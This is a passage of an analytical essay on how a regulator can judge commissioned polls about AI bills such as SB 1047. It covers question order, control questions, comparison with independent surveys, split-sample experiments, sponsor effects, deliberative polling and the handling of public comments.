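American courts have judged paid surveys for decades, because companies often commission them to show, for instance, that customers confuse two brands. Diamond and colleagues point out that a survey made for a lawsuit is more likely than other surveys to address the disputed question, but also more likely to favour the side that paid for it. The same is true of a poll commissioned for a debate over a bill.

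The regulator should read the questions in the order respondents saw them. In a 1980 case between the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds and Loew's Theatres, the surveyors told people how much tar each cigarette contained before asking which they preferred, and the court recognised the bias. The Chamber's poll has a similar flaw. Just before the question on SB 1047, respondents read that experts expected AI to bring California up to $400 billion in investment and 11 million new jobs within five years. The state had about 18 million jobs at the time. After reading this, 80% said it was important for California to lead the AI industry, and the next screen described a bill that might drive jobs away.

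Courts also look at how a survey treats people with no opinion. The pollster can make everyone answer, offer a "don't know" option, or first ask whether people have an opinion and put the main question only to those who do. Making everyone answer overstates the number of people with opinions, because some respondents guess. Asking first can understate it, because some people say they have no opinion to avoid further questions. If a poll shows a majority with both of these methods, the regulator can be fairly confident that the majority is real.

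Controls matter most when a sponsor claims that something caused an opinion. Suppose 40% of people who watch an advertisement come away with a false belief about a product. Some already held the belief, and others are guessing. If 8% of a control group hold the same belief after watching a version without the misleading claim, that claim accounts for the other 32 points. A pollster can do the same with a bill by giving one group the sponsor's description and another group only the bill's title.

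A control question does a similar job within a single group. The makers of Teflon defended their trademark with a survey in which 68% of people called Teflon a brand name. That figure alone proves little, because some people might call anything a brand name. But 75% of the same people called Jell-O, which is a brand, a brand name, and only 13% said the same of aspirin, which is not. In an AI poll, the control question could ask about a bill that does not exist. If a third of respondents support the fictional bill, 45% support for the real one is much weaker evidence of public backing.

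Diamond and colleagues say agree-or-disagree questions need controls, or statements balanced in both directions, because people tend to agree with whatever they read. By that standard, a court would give little weight to most of the statements in TechNet's surveys.

Neither respondents nor interviewers should know who is paying. In one experiment, people gave different answers about a city's mayoral primary depending on whether the poll came from a university or from a newspaper that had taken a side. An online poll has no interviewer, but the questionnaire can still reveal the sponsor. A New York court excluded a survey of prison administrators that began by asking them to help the state defend a lawsuit. A respondent who has just read three questions about startups, jobs and competition with China can probably guess who the sponsor is.

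The client may still help write the questions. Diamond and colleagues accept lawyers helping to design a survey because a judge can read and assess the questions, whoever suggested them. They want lawyers kept out of interviewing, tabulating and interpreting the answers because those steps are harder for a judge to inspect. For the same reason, a regulator should spend less time asking who drafted a poll and more time comparing the press release with the topline.

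### Step 3: Compare it with independent surveys

Next, the regulator should look for surveys on the same subject from organisations with no stake in the rule. These rarely mention a particular bill, but they show what people think before a sponsor describes the bill to them.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans' views of AI for Our World in Data, a research publication. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, because opt-in polls can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew Research Center found 3% when it asked a random sample. All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, although they asked about it in different ways.

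Comparing a Pew poll with one by Quinnipiac University helps in judging commissioned polls. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Quinnipiac's, which had no middle answer, asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% chose harm and 34% good. The negative share was almost the same in both, but the positive share was nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. Part of that gap comes from asking about good and harm instead of excitement and concern. Still, a sponsor could make the public look much more enthusiastic about AI just by leaving out the middle answer.

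Surveys on the pace of AI development agree more closely. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, October 2026) summarises a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation, and was published with a topline and an account of the methods. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view, even though 16% of respondents were not sure.

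Answers to similar questions can vary even without a sponsor's influence. In a YouGov poll of 9–11 May, 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. YouGov (2026) asked a similar question about three weeks later, and the results by party (71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans) imply a total of about 65%. A commissioned poll that differs from an independent one by five or six points may therefore be honest. By comparison, the Chamber's 28% was 29 points below the universities' 57%.

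A regulator can also check a sponsor's finding against independent surveys. In TechNet's June 2025 poll, 70% of voters were concerned that adversaries like China could be winning in AI. AP-NORC asked adults how important several goals should be to the government. About eight in ten rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. People can worry about China when a pollster raises the subject and still rank competing with China below other goals.

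A second result in the Chamber's poll needs the same check. Voters said by 51% to 25% that AI policy was best addressed at the federal rather than the state level. A month later, the AI Policy Institute's joint poll with Dean Ball asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, and 47% wanted California to take the lead while 34% wanted only federal rules. A national Fox News poll that Balara reported offered more choices, and 28% favored leaving oversight to the technology industry, 26% to state governments, 24% to Congress and 11% to the president. Support for the states was almost the same in the Chamber's and Fox's polls, but the federal majority disappeared once respondents could also choose the industry.

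Independent pollsters ask leading questions too. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were at least somewhat concerned. Roser took this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But respondents were given no reasons to doubt the risk, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely.

### Step 4: Ask the question again

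If the poll still matters after these checks, the regulator can commission a split-sample experiment that compares the sponsor's description of the rule with its opponents' description and a bare summary. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions, the number of interviews needed for each version is roughly:

n = 3.92 / d²

Here d is the difference written as a fraction, so 10 points is 0.10. The table's last column assumes that weighting reduces precision as much as it did in AIPI's July poll, where 1,000 interviews seem to have given the precision of about 355.

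| Difference to detect | Interviews per version | Interviews per version with heavy weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 4,400 |
| 10 points | 390 | 1,100 |
| 20 points | 100 | 280 |
| 34 points (the Chamber's poll against the joint poll) | 35 | 100 |

With 4,400 interviews, a state agency could have tested the Chamber's description of SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety's, the joint one and the bill's title alone. A few hundred interviews would have been enough to find out whether the Chamber's wording caused most of its result.

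An opt-in panel is good enough for testing the effect of a poll's wording. Diamond and colleagues advise that such samples are weak for estimating what share of the public holds a view but generally sufficient for comparing randomly assigned groups, because whatever is unusual about the panel affects every group alike. The comparison can mislead if the wording has a different effect on the kind of people the panel lacks. For example, if people who never join panels are more easily swayed by a warning about jobs, the experiment will understate the warning's effect.

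The regulator should decide in advance how she will read the results. If a majority supports the rule under every description, including the opponents', she can treat that support as solid. If the majority changes sides depending on the description, most people probably have no settled opinion, and she should say so in her decision instead of choosing the version she likes. This also answers the complaint that nobody can write a neutral description, because she can test the descriptions each side would choose instead.

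### Step 5: Estimate the sponsor effect, if the data allow it

Analysts of election polls often correct for a polling firm's usual lean. The same idea applied to sponsors gives a simple model:

result = true opinion + sponsor effect + chance error

A single poll gives only one number, but the model has three unknowns. Chance error is the easiest to handle because the sample size gives its likely range. To separate the other two, the regulator needs either repeated polls on the same question from several sponsors or an unbiased poll for comparison.

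Polls from sponsors on opposite sides may not cancel each other out, because one side may produce more of them. Five polls of Californians came from interested parties. The Chamber's found 28% support, the one from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm found 77%, and AIPI's three found 59%, 65% and 70%.

| Method | Calculation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Average all five polls | (28 + 77 + 59 + 65 + 70) / 5 | 59.8% |
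| Average each side first, then the two sides | (28 + 67.75) / 2 | 47.9% |
| Joint poll by AIPI and Ball | none | 62% |
| University poll | none | 57% |

The first method comes close to the joint poll only because supporters of the bill bought four of the five polls. If the Chamber had bought three more polls with the same result, the plain average would also have been 47.9%. A regulator who used it would get an answer that depended on each side's polling budget.

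Averaging by side removes that problem but gives a worse answer. If the joint poll's 62% was the true figure, the Chamber's sponsor effect was −34 points and the supporters' averaged +5.75. The mean of those two effects is about −14, so averaging by side gives a figure about 14 points below 62%. The two sides' biases cancel out only if they are equal and opposite, and nothing ensures that they are. Here the method favors whichever side writes the more extreme question.

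The estimates also depend on which poll is the standard. Against the university poll, the Chamber's effect shrinks to −29 and the supporters' effect grows to almost +11. Even a single sponsor's effect may vary between polls on the same bill. AIPI's three polls ranged over 11 points, although the bill and the public debate were changing too.

A regulator with no neutral poll could assume that effects like these are typical. Measured against the joint poll, the five sponsor effects have a typical size (the square root of the average squared effect) of about 17 points, roughly the chance error of an unbiased poll of nine people. Most of this comes from the Chamber's poll. Without it, the typical size is about 9 points, equivalent to an unbiased poll of roughly 30 people. In either case, doubling a sponsored poll's sample from 1,000 to 2,000 adds almost nothing to its value as evidence.

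The experiment in Step 4 gives the best estimate of the sponsor effect. If 30% support a rule under the sponsor's wording and 60% under the joint wording, the sponsor effect is −30 points for that question. The regulator could then add 30 points to the sponsor's result, but she would already have a better figure from her own interviews. She shouldn't apply the correction to the same sponsor's next poll unless the wording is nearly identical.

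### Questionnaires that both sides write

A regulator can also try to prevent bias before interviews begin, as courts have done. In *Scott v. City of New York*, the two sides negotiated a survey with a magistrate judge's help, tested it several times and had a neutral firm carry it out. An official manual for federal judges recommended in 1985 that parties show each other their questions before polling. Parties have rarely done so, and the current edition encourages the exchange but doesn't require it.

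Diamond and colleagues explain that parties are reluctant to show their survey questions to the other side because they could then no longer quietly drop a survey that goes badly. The same disclosure would help a regulator, who otherwise has no way of knowing how many polls a sponsor threw away.

An agency could encourage firms to share their questions early by announcing that it will give substantial weight only to polls whose questions it has published before the interviews. In one advertising case, a judge invited both companies to submit survey plans, and the plaintiff changed its plan on his advice because it could expect the revised survey to count for more. Colson and Ball's joint poll on SB 1047 shows that opponents can agree on a questionnaire. If the two sides cannot agree by a deadline, each can submit its own description and the agency can test both in a split sample.

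### Giving people more time and information

A deliberative poll measures what people think after they have learned about a subject. The political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

In October 2025 Fishkin's group at Stanford ran a deliberative poll on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which regulates algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. By comparing them with control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not deliberate, the organisers can separate the effect of the event from that of, say, a week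 of bad news about AI.

The samples are small. In a simple comparison, the national participants would have to differ from their control group by about nine points, and the Coloradans by about 18, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing each person's answers before and after is more precise, but a Colorado legislator would still learn little about close questions from 52 constituents.

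The political theorist Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that discussion favours people who are used to being listened to, so a group's conclusions may mostly reflect the views of its more educated and confident members. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein showed that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme when they talk. He thought deliberative polls less prone to this, because they mix people with different views, use moderators and let participants answer in private. Whoever writes the briefing materials can also influence answers much as the writer of a poll question can, and over a longer period. The results of a deliberative poll describe what people might think if they had spent days on the subject, which voters at the next election will not have done.

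The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a cheaper method. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, it surveyed 1,202 adults online in the summer of 2025 for about 20 minutes each. Respondents read background on AI and then a proposal to test AI programs before companies or governments could use them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against before giving their own view.

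A majority of respondents found each of the ten arguments convincing. Between 77% and 84% found each of the five arguments in favour convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for the five against. The strongest opposing argument was that federal officials could build their own political biases into the tests. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. This result is harder to dismiss than one from a poll that presents only one side, because respondents took the opposing arguments seriously and most still favoured the proposal.

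The survey has weaknesses that Step 2 would reveal. In the published questionnaire, every supporting argument comes before the opposing one. The introduction compares testing AI to testing new drugs, and the first supporting argument repeats the comparison. Respondents came from opt-in panels and could not choose "don't know" on the final question. Because everyone read the arguments, nobody can tell how much they changed people's minds. Giving a random quarter of the sample the proposal without arguments would have shown this at little extra cost.

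### Comments as arguments

The same regulator may also receive thousands of letters. A count of letters is even weaker evidence of public opinion than a commissioned poll, because nobody drew a sample, so she should read them for arguments and facts. Her staff can answer each argument once, however many people sent it, and give full attention to a point that only one engineer raised.

Numbers still help detect fraud. In the net neutrality case, the Federal Communications Commission could have written to 400 randomly chosen signers and asked whether they had sent the comments filed under their names. If all of them had replied, the estimated share of fake comments would have been accurate to within about five percentage points. Even 50 replies would have exposed a campaign in which nearly every signature was fake. A few denials would not have proved fraud, because some people forget what they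 signed.

### Time, money and technical rules

Money is not the main obstacle. One panel company recommended a rate of 67 cents for a five-minute survey to Gary Langer. At that rate, 4,400 respondents would cost about $3,000, plus the panel's and the pollster's fees. A random sample or a deliberative poll costs far more, and only a major decision would justify the expense.

Time is harder to find. US federal agencies generally need the White House budget office's approval before putting the same questions to ten or more members of the public, and the required notice periods alone take 90 days. A state legislature may have only days. The Chamber publicised its figure on SB 1047 too late for anyone to run an experiment. An official with so little time can still take the first three steps, and should ignore any poll that arrives too late for her to read its questionnaire. Agencies that expect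 to write several AI rules could hire a neutral polling firm and get approval for a general survey in advance.

Strict rules could also make a regulator throw away useful evidence. A sponsor may be the only one who has polled on a subject, and some of its results go against its interest. Courts give more weight to statements that hurt the person who made them, and she can do the same with polls. By that standard, the Chamber's failure to find a majority against SB 1047 is credible, and so is the 47% result that AIPI left out of its July press release. She should ask for the rest of the questionnaire before relying on either, because wording that helped the sponsor in one question may have produced the unwelcome figure in another.

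The hardest objection is that most people know too little about AI for their opinions to guide technical rules, but many officials know little about it too. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Of those surveyed, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed. Their support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% in a year that included the release of ChatGPT. Officials have probably learned more since, and they have staff and expert advisers that voters lack, but a rule that excluded opinions based on limited knowledge would have excluded many of theirs too.

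A regulator should separate questions about public values from technical ones. A good survey can show whether people would accept slower or more expensive AI products in return for safety tests, because that depends on what they value. Whether the tests should apply to models trained with 10^26 computing operations, or some other number, is a technical question. A regulator who receives a poll on that threshold should set the poll aside and ask the sponsor for its engineers' analysis.
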